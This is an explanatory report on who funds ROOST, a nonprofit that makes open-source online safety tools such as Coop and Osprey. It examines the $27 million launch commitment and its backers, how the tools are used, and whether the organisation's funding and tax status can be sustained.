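# Who funds ROOST: the $27 million launch commitment, its corporate and philanthropic backers, and what their money implies

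## What is ROOST, and why did it seek donated money?

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a US nonprofit that makes free software for finding, reviewing and reporting harmful material on online services. It launched on 10 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, with more than $27 million from technology companies, foundations and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Its two main products are Coop, a console where moderators review flagged content, and Osprey, a rules engine that automates the response to suspicious activity. Any organisation may download both and run them on its own servers.

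"Trust and safety" is the industry's name for finding and acting on abuse, fraud and illegal content on an online service. The most serious part of that work concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which US platforms must report once they know of it. ROOST publishes its tools as open-source software, which anyone may use, study, change and redistribute under its licence. ROOST is legally a public charity, and donors can deduct their gifts from tax. Public charities are US tax-exempt organisations under section 501(c)(3) that are not private foundations, usually because they have broad financial support. ROOST supplies only tools, and each platform still decides what its users may post.

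### Building the same tools again

The idea behind ROOST predates the organisation. In June 2023 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published a set of reports on the future of online spaces. *Building Open Trust and Safety Tools*, one of these reports, was written by the consultants Derek Slater and Betsy Masiello, who had held workshops and interviews with about fifty practitioners. The report describes trust and safety as a loop in which a service detects a possible violation, decides what to do about it, logs the decision, and accounts for it to users and regulators. Each stage needs software. A young service can get by with customer-support products such as Zendesk or Jira, but as complaints multiply it needs a rules engine to sort them and a console where people can judge the hard cases.

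Slater and Masiello thought some of this software was much easier to share than the rest. A program that detects hate speech is built around one company's definition of hate speech, so another company must rework it heavily. A review queue works much the same way whatever the reviewers are looking for. Alex Feerst, a former head of trust and safety at the publishing platform Medium, told them that rules engines were part of the "core plumbing" of the work, and that services were similar enough that each didn't have to invent its own.

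Most companies built their own safety tools because, for years, the market offered few suitable products and they hesitated to let outsiders near private messages and moderation logs. Juliet Shen, who worked on safety products at Snap, Grindr and Google before joining ROOST, told the technology newsletter Platformer that most of the engineers and product managers interviewed for the project were frustrated at starting from nothing at every company. In Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding it needs* (2025), Casey Newton added that engineers often left such tools half finished when they moved to other work. Much of this testimony comes from people who wanted the project funded, and none of it measures how much money the duplication wastes.

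### The Smyte shutdown

Buying from a supplier carries a different risk, which ROOST's founders illustrate with the story of Smyte. Engineers who had worked at Google and Instagram founded the company in San Francisco in 2014. Customers connected their services to Smyte's API, an interface that lets one program call another, and Smyte scanned what users uploaded for spam, fraud and harassment. The start-up had raised over $6 million, according to Shnidman's *Smyte Leaves Customers in the Lurch*, and its clients included Zendesk, Indiegogo and Meetup.

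Twitter bought Smyte on 21 June 2018. UPI (2018) reported that neither company disclosed the terms. Laurie Voss, co-founder of npm, a service that distributes code to JavaScript programmers, wrote that word of the sale arrived at six in the morning and that Smyte shut its API thirty minutes later. This prevented programmers from publishing packages on npm and new users from registering. Some Smyte customers had multi-year contracts, according to a TechCrunch report cited by 9to5Mac (2018). Smyte replaced its website with a notice that it was closing immediately.

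Mike Montano, Twitter's vice-president of engineering, said the company had examined Smyte's operations before the purchase and concluded that it could not keep collecting customers' data and still meet its own standards. Twitter also phoned customers to match them with other suppliers. It later admitted that it could have handled the notice better, according to an update to The Daily Swig's *Anti-abuse services said to have been terminated with no warning*.

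Discord, the chat platform, does not appear in the customer lists that these outlets printed in 2018. The evidence for its involvement comes from ROOST's launch letter and from Newton's 2025 article, for which he interviewed Clint Smith, Discord's chief legal officer and the chair of ROOST's board. Smith said that Discord then had to build things that Snap, Reddit and others had already built and kept to themselves. Discord's in-house work included the rules engine now called Osprey. *Osprey*, by Miller and Ayu, shows that the company's engineers labelled its architecture "Smite/Osprey" when they described it publicly. They do not explain the name "Smite", though it seems to echo the lost supplier's name.

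Slater and Masiello estimated from an initial scan of market data that other companies had acquired as many as a third of all trust and safety start-ups in the previous decade. It is unclear how typical Smyte was, because the estimate does not cover how many buyers then cut customers off, and Smyte is the only such case they name.

### Why donors and not customers

The risk of losing a supplier does not by itself justify donations, because customers might simply pay for a more dependable one. ROOST's president, Camille François, gave a further reason in *Launching ROOST*, a letter of thanks, where she wrote that foundations were joining forces "to address a market failure around safety technology". The letter does not develop the argument, but Slater and Masiello had made a fuller one in 2023. They reasoned that much of the harm from a badly moderated service falls on people other than its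 owners, so the owners consider only part of the harm and spend too little on preventing it. The Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023), the main volume of the series, urged philanthropies to fund initiatives aimed at such failures.

That reasoning explains why companies spend too little on safety in general. Shared code adds what economists call the free-rider problem. Once someone publishes a tool under an open licence, a company that paid nothing can use it as fully as one that paid for everything. In a hypothetical case, a review console costs $5 million to build and would save each of twenty platforms $1 million. Together they would gain $20 million, but no platform would recover the cost of building it alone, and each does best if it waits for the others to pay. A vendor can fund the work by keeping the code closed and charging for access, but then platforms that cannot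 afford it go without, even though supplying another copy would cost almost nothing. A donor who wants no return can pay the $5 million and let all twenty use the console.

A large platform, however, will build a tool itself if it values the tool at more than its full cost, as Discord did. The difficulty comes when it considers giving the tool away. In 2023, Discord told Slater and Masiello that it wanted to release its rules engine and hoped to find a steward to maintain it. According to Miller and Ayu, separating the engine from Discord's internal systems took five engineers several months. Much of the benefit of that work goes to other companies.

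Maintenance then costs money for as long as anyone uses the code, because abusers keep changing their methods. Neglect can do damage. In *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, Khan (2025) cites log4j, a widely used component whose security flaw showed how much responsibility a handful of developers can carry. In their Techdirt article *To Foster Competition In Social Media, Invest In Open Source Trust And Safety Tools*, Masiello and Slater proposed that philanthropy and companies jointly fund an organisation to maintain such tools, and ROOST is close to what they proposed.

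In Discord's *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety*, Smith says companies have a self-interested reason to contribute rather than wait for others to do so, because threats that grow on poorly protected small platforms later reach the large ones. A big company therefore gains when smaller platforms defend themselves, and may find a donation worthwhile even though others benefit too. It still has reason to give less than the tools are worth to everyone together. Newton noticed that Meta, Reddit and Snap were missing from the launch partners. Free riding could explain their absence, since the licence lets them use the code without donating, but so could many other motives, and Meta had by then released free safety software of its own.

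### Vendors and existing free tools

Several vendors already sold moderation software when ROOST arrived. After Smyte shut down, its competitor Sift Science quickly advertised to the stranded customers. The market supplied replacements, but not code that a customer could keep running after its vendor disappeared.

ROOST's evidence on price is weaker than its language suggests. It argues that small teams must choose between expensive vendors, engineers they do not have, and no safety infrastructure. According to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026), Coop costs the messaging platform Kyodo $260 a month, 60% less than the alternatives, which implies that the alternatives cost about $650. A price of $650 a month would not shut many businesses out of the market. ROOST does not name the alternatives or say whether they offered the same functions. ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) reports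 a far larger saving, about 95% of a safety team's costs, at an unnamed organisation with tens of millions of users.

The existence of free tools is a harder objection, because large companies have given some away for years without a charity to organise them. Microsoft's PhotoDNA computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of an image and compares it with those of known CSAM, which catches copies even after small alterations. Google offers a matching service to other platforms, and Cloudflare offers one to its customers. Meta went further and published the code of its photo and video matching programs, and later of Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, which labels, matches and acts on copies of material that a platform has already identified. If every company waited for the others, none of these tools would exist. But CSAM may be a special case, because it is illegal everywhere and companies therefore need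 not agree on a content policy before they share a detector.

These tools also leave much of the work undone, because matching finds only material that someone has already catalogued. Detecting new images requires a classifier, a program that estimates how likely an unfamiliar image is to show abuse. Google provides one free, and OpenAI released another in November 2026. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that applicants for such classifiers must first show that they can review what the software flags and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for these reports. A small company with no review console therefore cannot obtain the free classifier.

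Slater and Masiello had found the same gap in 2023. A quick search of GitHub, the code-sharing site, turned up more than five hundred libraries for classifying content, but the open rules engines and ticketing systems they found were all general-purpose. ROOST now calls Coop the only free tool that offers both review and reporting. The market-failure argument is therefore much more convincing for this connecting software than for detection tools, which companies have repeatedly shared for their own reasons.

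### From Columbia to Paris

François, a founding member of the Atlantic Council's task force, took its proposal to Columbia University, where she taught at the School of International and Public Affairs. In February 2024 she and the school's dean announced a Trust and Safety Tooling Consortium at its Institute of Global Politics. According to Columbia SIPA (2024), the consortium planned to survey existing tools, learn what platforms and users needed, and find ways to sustain open tools. According to ROOST's *Meet Our Team*, Shen was instrumental in developing the project there. She became head of product when the project became an organisation.

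Eli Sugarman co-founded ROOST and became vice-chair of its board. He was then a senior fellow at the Special Competitive Studies Project, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Eli Sugarman* describes as a Schmidt philanthropy, and had earlier directed the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Cyber Initiative, a ten-year, $160 million grant programme. In Project Liberty's *5 insights on the future of Trust & Safety* (2024), he argued that governments were better placed than foundations to reform the largest companies, and that foundations should concentrate on small and midsize platforms. He wanted those platforms to have open-source tools that someone would maintain.

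From the start, the Hewlett Foundation funded the research that led to ROOST, including Slater and Masiello's study. In July 2023 it awarded $2.9 million over twelve months to Global Impact, a charity that administers funds for other donors, to set up a Future of Online Trust and Safety Fund (Hewlett Foundation, *Global Impact*, 2023). That fund then paid for the Columbia consortium. By February 2024 its contributors also included the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Omidyar Network, Google and Discord. Google and Discord later backed ROOST as well.

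The $2.9 million is not the cost of the Columbia phase, because the fund had other donors, covered the whole trust and safety field, and at Columbia supported a wider teaching and research programme as well as the consortium. Neither Hewlett's grant record nor Columbia's announcement gives the consortium's share. The browser maker Mozilla also contributed, but Mozilla's *ROOST* mentions only "a small seed grant", without an amount. Schmidt's organisations provided labour, and François thanks Mark Greaves and his team there for helping to turn the university project into a nonprofit within a few months.

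Mozilla and Columbia also ran a series of meetings on AI, openness and safety. The second, held in the months before the Paris summit, brought together more than 45 specialists. Mozilla says it shaped some of ROOST's priorities. François, ROOST's president, presented the new organisation in Paris. ROOST planned to begin with tools for detecting and reporting CSAM, classifiers for other kinds of harm, and review consoles designed to make viewing such material less of a strain on moderators.

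## How much was committed, and who gave it?

On the day it launched, ROOST announced in a press release, *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative to Provide Free, Open-Source* (2025), that it had "raised more than $27 million for its first four years of operations". ROOST credited philanthropies and technology companies together and has not published how much each of them gave.

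### The $27 million and the $28 million

A slightly higher figure appeared within days. François's launch letter gave "$28 million in initial funding", and a week after the launch Columbia SIPA (2025) put the sum at "over $28 million". A total just above $28 million is also more than $27 million, but an organisation that already had $28 million would normally announce the larger number. A donor may have committed another million around the time of the summit, or François may have rounded up. ROOST has not explained the difference. The $27 million is the better figure to quote because it comes from the press release, the only source that states how many years the money should cover.

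The word "raised" leaves open how much cash ROOST had. Suppose a foundation promises a charity $4 million over four years and pays the first $1 million immediately. The charity can truthfully announce that it has raised $4 million, although it has received only $1 million. Its accounts may not make this obvious, because under US accounting rules a charity records an unconditional pledge as income when the donor makes it, even if the cash arrives years later. If the donor attaches conditions, such as finishing a product, the charity may never receive the remaining $3 million.

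The reference to four years suggests that at least some donors committed money over several years. ROOST did not state how much it had received by February 2025, or whether later payments depended on conditions. The $27 million is best described as a commitment, because no source shows that ROOST had received it all. It is also unclear whether the total includes in-kind contributions (code, staff time or services given in place of money), though François's word "funding" suggests money alone.

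Five of the nine founding partners, ROOST's name for its main backers at launch, are not technology companies. Press coverage nonetheless made technology companies look like the main source of the money. Platformer attributed the $27 million to "Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others". Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) described an initiative from the same four companies, naming Google's parent, Alphabet, instead of Google, and mentioned no foundation in its opening summary. Companies could have given most of the money or a minority of it.

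### The four technology companies

Discord's reasons for backing ROOST go back to the loss of Smyte. In the press release, Clint Smith added that the company regards safety as "a common good". According to its *Safer Internet Day 2025* (2025), Discord promised technology and employees' expertise as well as funding. The most substantial piece of that technology is the rules engine Osprey.

Roblox runs an online games platform that is popular with children. In *How Becoming a Founding Partner of a New Open-Source Initiative Is Key* (2025), the company explained that it can protect users on its own platform but has little power to protect them once they move to another. It also expected to use the machine-learning expertise of ROOST's community to improve its own models.

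Roblox made the most specific in-kind promise of any backer. It promised to release a new version of its voice safety classifier, which detects abuse in speech, by the end of March 2025, and models for other kinds of content later that year. People had already downloaded the first version nearly 22,000 times. Roblox released that version in 2024, before ROOST existed, so it might well have published the next one without ROOST.

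Roblox has kept contributing. Roblox (2026) reported that the third version of the classifier catches 61% of violations when set to wrongly flag 1% of acceptable speech, and that downloads had passed 70,000. In 2026 ROOST added the classifier and two other Roblox tools to its Model Community, a forum where safety teams and developers test open models. One of these tools detects attempts to obtain or share personal information. The other, Sentinel, combines weak signals across a user's recent messages to find patterns such as grooming, where no single message would justify action.

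ROOST's community seems to have given Roblox some of the help it wanted. After members gave feedback, Roblox made Sentinel easier to install on other companies' systems and added a way for teams to test it on their own data. Neither organisation has put a cash value on these tools.

An executive at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave a reason close to ROOST's own, writing that companies and nonprofits strain their technical and financial resources by rebuilding existing safety tools. The launch announcements do not mention any specific OpenAI technology. OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that judges content against a policy the user has written, and ROOST now suggests pairing it with faster and cheaper models.

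Google's reasons appear only secondhand. François thanked the company for its commitment to making child safety tools more accessible to smaller services, and pointed to its Content Safety API, which helps other companies find CSAM. Project Liberty's *Introducing ROOST, a suite of open source tools to advance online safety* (2025) suggested that ROOST could integrate the API into its tools. Google already offered the API for free, so integration would make it easier to use but would not be a new gift.

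### Schmidt and the foundations

Eric Schmidt said that ROOST would give small companies and nonprofits technology they lacked, and that its open approach would encourage innovation. His organisations had lent staff before the launch, in addition to whatever money he gave.

ROOST has described this backer in three ways. The press release names Schmidt. François's letter thanks "Schmidt Entities" and mentions both Schmidt and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which he chairs. ROOST's partners page, *Who we work with*, later listed the Special Competitive Studies Project but not Schmidt. These names may all refer to one gift, but they don't establish who paid it.

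The Miami-based John S. and James L. Knight Foundation is a large funder of journalism and the arts. It had $2.53 billion in assets at the end of 2024, according to Siviq's *John S and James L Knight Foundation*, a compilation of tax data. Knight had already paid for research into how companies manage content on their platforms. Its president, Maribel Pérez Wadsworth, expected ROOST to put that research to practical use.

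The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, in Boston, funds charitable uses of AI and data science. Its president, Vilas Dhar, argued that online safety should move from separate, closed systems to shared ones that anyone can extend.

AI Collaborative is a philanthropic group led by Martin Tisné, who wanted essential safety tools to be available to more than just the best-funded organisations. Tisné was also one of the envoys for the Paris summit, where the French government made ROOST's launch an official outcome.

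Project Liberty Institute is part of Project Liberty, businessman Frank McCourt's campaign to give people more control over their digital lives. Sheila Warren of the institute said developers and platform managers needed modern safety tools if a decentralised internet was to protect its users. None of these four philanthropies announced an in-kind contribution at the launch.

### Funders and partners

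Separately from the founding partners, François thanked seventeen "launch partners", including Microsoft, Mozilla, Bluesky, GitHub, Hugging Face and Zoom. Launch partners support or work with ROOST but don't necessarily give it money. According to Platformer, partners agreed to use the tools and contribute code back.

These partners described different kinds of work. Wikimedia planned to develop some tools jointly with ROOST. The Rescue Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst planned to publish free software for child safety teams and investigators. Cinder, which sells moderation software, expected to contribute to ROOST's components and use them for its own customers. Bluesky mainly looked forward to having the tools, which it hoped would help small services protect users and comply with regulations. François thanked Microsoft for its engagement but did not mention a donation, so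 there is no basis for counting it as a funder.

ROOST's labels, "founding partner" and "partner", are only a rough guide to who paid. Mozilla is listed as a partner, although it gave the small seed grant that preceded the launch. Columbia's Institute of Global Politics is a founding partner on the later page, although its main contribution was to house the project with other donors' money. That page lists ten founding partners, up from nine in the press release, because it adds the institute and replaces Schmidt with the Special Competitive Studies Project. It also lists sixteen other partners, now that the Tech Coalition, an industry association that fights child sexual exploitation online, no longer appears. ROOST does not give a reason.

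Meta, Reddit and Snap appear on neither the launch list nor the later page. They could have given anonymously, but there is no sign that they did.

### The one gift with a published amount

Only the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has published an amount that probably went to ROOST. Its *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (17 December 2024) announced $73.5 million in charitable contributions for the year, including support for "a new hub for open source trust and safety software". The grant list shows $1 million for a recipient named "Trust & Safety Tooling Hub", and only four grants on the list were larger.

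The list does not mention ROOST, which launched eight weeks later, but the match is strong. The grant's purpose, like ROOST's, was to deliver open-source trust and safety tools to companies of all sizes. The name also resembles that of ROOST's forerunner at Columbia SIPA, the Trust and Safety Tooling Consortium, which McGovern had helped fund.

If the hub was ROOST, and ROOST counted the grant in its total, McGovern supplied less than 4% of the money, and more than $26 million came from the other eight founding partners and any donors ROOST has not named. If those eight partners gave all of that, they averaged over $3 million each, though there is no reason to think they gave equal amounts.

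The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *As the World Races to Accelerate AI, Public Institutions Must Build the* lists 149 grants for 2025, none of them to ROOST or the hub. Many other 2024 recipients received money again, including the child-safety organisation Thorn. McGovern may have meant its $1 million to last several years, so the omission does not show that it withdrew its support.

For the other eight founding partners, the evidence of a cash gift is of uneven quality, and none of it includes an amount.

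| Founding partner | Best evidence that it gave money |
|---|---|
| Discord | Discord stated that it was contributing funding |
| Project Liberty Institute | Project Liberty counted it among the partners providing "backing and funding" |
| Eric Schmidt | François thanked him for "generous and early support" |
| Google, OpenAI and Roblox | Platformer named them among the sources of the $27 million |
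| Knight Foundation and AI Collaborative | ROOST named them as founding partners and credited philanthropies with part of the total |

Roblox's launch announcement does not mention money. Roblox probably gave some, since both Platformer and Bloomberg Government connected it with the $27 million, but its published commitments concern software.

### What tax returns can reveal

US law does not require ROOST to name its donors publicly. A public charity files a yearly return, Form 990, and one that receives large gifts must usually attach a list of contributors called Schedule B. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sees the names, but the charity may remove names and addresses from the public copy. The amounts can stay visible, so a reader might learn that someone gave $5 million without learning who it was.

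An outsider can follow money out of a public charity more easily than into it, because the charity must be more open about its grants than about its donors. Global Impact, which ran the fund behind the Columbia consortium, reported $274 million in contributions and grants for the year to June 2025 in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. It confirmed there that it had to complete Schedule B. It also had to itemise its grants of more than $5,000 to US organisations.

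The best way to trace a donation to ROOST is therefore through the donor's records, which vary by type of donor. Private foundations file Form 990-PF, which the IRS's *Return of Private Foundation* (2024) marks as open to public inspection. A foundation must list each grant it paid during the year, with the recipient and amount, and separately list any grants it has approved for future payment. A return could therefore show both a first instalment to ROOST and any amount pledged for later.

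Companies have no equivalent obligation. Their tax returns are confidential, so a gift from Discord, Google, OpenAI or Roblox becomes public only if the company or ROOST discloses it, or if the company paid through its own private foundation. Many industry associations publish the scale of fees they charge members, which lets outsiders estimate what each company pays. François stressed that ROOST "is not a corporate membership organization", so there are no membership fees on which to base an estimate. If Schmidt paid his gift personally, his tax return is confidential too, but a private foundation under his control would have to report the gift.

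Intermediaries can also make grants harder to trace. The Hewlett Foundation recorded its 2023 grant for that fund under Global Impact's name, so a search for Columbia's consortium could easily miss it. The grant ended before ROOST launched and was almost certainly not part of the $27 million, but a later donor could have given through an intermediary in a similar way.

Knight should be the easiest of the remaining backers to trace, because it is a private foundation and publishes its own returns, as the Knight Foundation (2024) did for 2023. The website Kindora lists Knight's largest grants, down to $800,000, and ROOST is not among them. The list includes $1.2 million for Columbia University, but that grant was for tools to help publishers earn money from readers. Kindora dates the grants to 2025, but several paid for election coverage in swing states, which suggests that they come from Knight's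 2024 return.

The payments listed for 2024 would not include a gift that Knight made at or after the launch, and Kindora's list would omit a gift below $800,000 in any year. Knight signed its 2024 return on 17 November 2025, according to Siviq. On the same timetable, it would sign its 2025 return, the first to cover ROOST's launch, in November 2026.

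## What has the money paid for, and can ROOST outlast it?

Most of what ROOST has released began as another organisation's software. *ROOST in Review* (François, 2025) describes four kinds of work in ROOST's first year: publishing existing code, securing donations of code from companies, reviving abandoned projects, and building new tools. ROOST's product announcements do not include costs, so its output gives only a rough idea of where the money went.

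### Buying and rebuilding Cove

Coop began as technology that ROOST bought in July 2025 from Cove, a start-up that hosted moderation software for companies including Notion. ROOST did not disclose the price. ROOST (2025) credited the purchase to philanthropic donations and free legal work by the law firm Perkins Coie, but did not name the donors. Their money may have been part of the $27 million or an addition to it.

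Cove's customers fared better than Smyte's, because ROOST bought the code to publish it, and Notion kept using the software. ROOST believes no independent nonprofit had bought a start-up's technology to turn it into a public good before.

The code needed months of work before other organisations could run it, because Cove had designed it as a service that Cove managed. ROOST released a first version, Coop v0, in February 2026 and version 1.0 in June. According to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, the June version was easier to install and let administrators change settings without going into the database. It also automatically added IP addresses to reports for the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

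Alex Garnett, who writes documentation at the social network Bluesky, installed Coop 1.0 the week it came out. In Off Protocol's podcast episode *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry*, he said that Coop's memory use had fallen from 20 gigabytes to about eight, so it could run on a server costing roughly $10 a month. He also found that Coop had no ready-made way to bring in a platform's posts, so each new user had to build that connection. Juliet Shen, ROOST's head of product, agreed that this was missing.

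Some of the planned simplification is late. In its May 2026 roadmap, ROOST intended version 1.0 to use a single database, PostgreSQL, by default. Its roadmap for the second half of the year listed a PostgreSQL-only option as future work, along with fixing memory leaks. According to ROOST, the messaging platform Kyodo was still running Coop with four separate data stores in November.

On 9 November 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance added Coop to its registry of more than 250 open projects, which also includes Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap. The alliance checked Coop against nine requirements, including an open licence, clear ownership, documentation and privacy. Governments and funders use the registry to find software they can adopt, so the listing may help ROOST raise money, but it does not show that many platforms use Coop.

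### Osprey and the staff

Discord donated Osprey, so ROOST did not have to buy it. ROOST published the code in late 2025 and has been adapting it for other companies since. Its staff watched analysts at Discord and Bluesky work and found that changing a rule meant editing files on GitHub, which slowed down non-programmers. ROOST is now building a way to manage rules without code.

ROOST also helps maintain Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, Meta's free program for matching known abuse material. The Tech Coalition handed the program's support sessions to ROOST in June 2025, according to ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0*.

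Much of this work depends on staff. In 2025 ROOST hired Anne Bertucio, who had led Google's open-source office, as chief operating officer. By November 2026 it also employed a second product manager, a community manager, a marketing manager, and a head of special projects whose duties include fundraising.

In May 2026, fifteen months after its launch, ROOST wrote that it had "not yet hired full-time engineers" for its development team, so contractors, part-time engineers, staff in other roles or outside contributors must have done the early rebuilding of Coop. Its later roadmap omits this statement, perhaps because ROOST had hired some engineers by then. Engineers' salaries are usually the largest cost of making software, so ROOST may have spent much less than its average budget in its first year and a half.

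### Who uses the tools?

There is better evidence of heavy use for Osprey than for Coop. ROOST names Bluesky, Discord and the messaging network Matrix as Osprey users. It reports that Osprey processes more than 50 million events (recorded actions, such as posts) a day at organisations like Bluesky.

Bluesky's staff confirm that they use Osprey. Garnett described it as the automated layer of Bluesky's moderation, working alongside Ozone, the program its human moderators use to review cases. Discord built Osprey, so only Bluesky and Matrix are new users.

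The podcast's show notes list Bluesky as a user of Coop too. But Garnett described only his own trial installation, and Bluesky's moderators work in Ozone.

Nearly all the evidence for Coop comes from ROOST. ROOST's most detailed example is Kyodo, where six reviewers handled about 5,600 cases in one week. Kyodo also sent NCMEC 19 reports in under two weeks, and ROOST wrote that these threats would otherwise have gone undetected. That claim is hard to establish because Kyodo had already been filing reports by hand, and ROOST gives no earlier figure for comparison.

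The 95% cost saving at an unnamed organisation is weaker evidence still, because ROOST has described it in two different ways. In June 2026 it reported the organisation's own estimate that its yearly spending on safety tools had fallen by about 95%, but in November it wrote that the safety team's costs had fallen by that much.

The difference is large. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on moderators and $200,000 on their software. Cutting the software bill by 95% saves $190,000, or about 16% of the $1.2 million total. The June version is more plausible, since Coop replaces software, not moderators. Even that figure would be too high if the organisation left out the time its engineers spend running Coop.

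Download figures do not show how many organisations use Coop. ROOST (2026) counted 2,057 unique cloners of Coop's code, meaning people or machines that copied it, up to 13 September 2026, but only 942 unique visitors to the code's web page. Automated systems probably did much of the copying, and many people who copy code never use it. But organisations can run Coop without telling ROOST, so it may also have uncounted users.

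### How long will the money last?

If ROOST spreads its $27 million launch commitment evenly over four years, it can spend $6.75 million a year, or $562,500 a month, until February 2029. On that schedule, it would have spent about $12.4 million by 10 December 2026 and have about $14.6 million left.

The real date depends on how fast ROOST spends. If it has spent only $4 million a year so far, it still has about $19.7 million, enough to spend $6.75 million a year until about November 2029, nine months longer. If ROOST paid for Cove out of the launch money, every $1 million of the price would make the money run out nearly eight weeks sooner. These calculations also assume that donors pay everything they promised.

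ROOST's annual tax return, Form 990, would replace the assumptions with actual figures for income, spending and assets. Web searches found no return for ROOST, whose tax number is 33-3305434, though one may exist. If ROOST's tax year is the calendar year, its 2025 return was due in May 2026, or in mid-November with the usual extension, and the IRS can take months to publish a return. US charities must give a copy of their returns to anyone who asks.

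The spending figure on the return will be more useful than the income figure for estimating how long ROOST's money will last, because income for 2025 may include several years of pledges.

ROOST itself treats future funding as uncertain. In both 2026 roadmaps it warned that some advanced features depend on "sustained resourcing and team growth".

### The public support test

Relying on a few large donors can also affect a charity's tax status. A charity funded mainly by donations usually has to pass the public support test, which checks whether its income comes from enough different sources. ROOST calls itself a public charity, but that label covers several classifications, and its tax return would show which one applies.

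The charity passes the test if at least a third of its total support is public, normally measured over the current year and the four before it. A gift from one person, company or private foundation counts as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support. Grants from governments, and generally those from other publicly supported charities, count in full.

Suppose a charity receives $27 million over five years from nine private donors, who give $3 million each. Only $540,000 of each gift, or 2% of the total, counts as public support. The nine gifts together therefore provide $4.86 million of public support, or 18%, which is well short of a third. Dividing the gifts unequally would not help, because no donor can count for more than 2%. With private donors alone, the charity would need at least seventeen to reach a third.

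Changing the mix of donors makes the test much easier to pass. If two of the nine were publicly supported charities, their $6 million would count in full and public support would rise to about 36%. The charity could also pass by keeping all nine private donors and adding a government grant of about $4.9 million.

The cap would apply to the Knight Foundation, a private foundation, and to Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox. But nine equal gifts are only an illustration. ROOST's backers may have given very different amounts, and some of the nonprofits among them may be publicly supported themselves.

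A charity with public support between 10% and a third can still qualify under a second test. It must show that it keeps trying to attract wider support, and the IRS also considers whether its board represents the public and whether the public benefits from its services. ROOST could argue that anyone may use its tools. A charity may also leave certain large, unexpected gifts out of the calculation. The IRS is less willing to allow this when the donor helped create the charity, so ROOST might struggle to exclude its launch gifts.

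None of this is urgent for ROOST, because the IRS treats a new charity as public for its first five tax years if, when it applies, it can reasonably expect to pass the public support test. If ROOST's first tax year was 2025, that period lasts until the end of 2029, by which time the launch money is due to have run out. ROOST would have to show enough public support from 2030. For that year, it could use its figures for either 2026 to 2030 or 2025 to 2029, because a charity that passes in one year also qualifies for the next.

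If ROOST failed the public support test, it would remain tax-exempt but become a private foundation, with much stricter limits on transactions with its major donors. Other private foundations would have to monitor how it spent their grants, which could make some of them reluctant to give.

### New grants and government money

The simplest way for ROOST to continue is for its founding partners to give again. Discord has a direct interest because it uses Osprey, and the other companies may still think safer small platforms protect their own users. Raising money is part of Bertucio's job, since ROOST hired her partly to find new ways for philanthropies, companies and researchers to create technology together. But no headline on ROOST's blog since the launch announces a new gift.

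ROOST's partnership with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, does not appear to have brought in cash. The two organisations signed the agreement in Paris in May 2026, at a meeting of G7 digital ministers. Mila (2026) described joint work on research, datasets and tools, beginning with the protection of young people who use chatbots. Canadian and French ministers praised the agreement, but the announcement mentions no payment to ROOST. The only government funding it describes is Canada's and Quebec's support for Mila.

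The partnership has given ROOST a new tool that it didn't have to build alone. In July, Mila (2026) released an early version of a model that checks a chatbot's replies, one at a time, for content that could encourage suicide. Mila developed the model, and ROOST makes it available to developers.

It is unclear whether a donor paid separately for ROOST's study of CSAM detection tools or ROOST is using its launch money. ROOST announced the study on 10 November 2026 and plans to measure where these tools fall short and publish a guide to evaluating them. Rebecca Portnoff, whom ROOST calls its first Scientific Fellow, leads the work.

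Government grants would particularly help ROOST because they count in full towards the public support test. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency already pays for the upkeep of open-source software that many others depend on, and Coop's place on the public goods registry could strengthen an application to a similar funder.

### Paid services and volunteers

ROOST could also charge for hosting Coop or helping companies run it. Cove was a hosted business before the sale, so some companies were evidently willing to pay for the software in that form. ROOST currently earns nothing from Kyodo's $260 a month, which all goes to servers and related services.

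Small customers alone probably could not fund ROOST. At about $650 a month, the implied price of Kyodo's alternatives, ROOST would need about 865 customers to bring in $6.75 million a year. If large companies paid $100,000 a year each, it would need 68. ROOST would not have to cover its whole budget this way, but even a quarter would take more than 200 small customers.

Hosting would also change what ROOST offers. Kyodo chose Coop partly because its users' data stays on its own systems, and a host would have to handle that data, including suspected CSAM. Garnett also pointed out that companies selling open-source software can benefit when the software is hard to run without them. ROOST has been working to make Coop easy to run, and income from hosting would give it less financial reason to keep doing so.

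The cheapest option is for users to maintain the software themselves. ROOST's launch partners promised to help, and more than 50 people have since contributed code, documentation, bug reports or reviews to Coop. Kyodo's chief executive said one problem he raised was fixed within two days. These contributions reduce ROOST's costs, but someone still has to check them, and a mistake can be serious in software that handles reports of child abuse.

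OpenSSL shows the risk of relying on users. This free encryption software protected a large share of the world's secure websites in April 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory. A volunteer had written the faulty code, and the experienced developer who reviewed it missed the error.

The project had very little money for such reviews. Steve Marquess, who managed its finances, reported that it received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Most of its income came from consulting and support contracts, which also took up developers' time. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies that depended on such software pledged millions of dollars to a fund for OpenSSL and similar projects only after the flaw became public.

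Unlike OpenSSL, ROOST has millions of dollars in commitments but few known users. OpenSSL's history suggests that more users alone will not bring in donations, because companies can depend on free software for years without paying for it. It also suggests that volunteers cannot fully replace paid engineers, whom ROOST was still trying to hire in May 2026.

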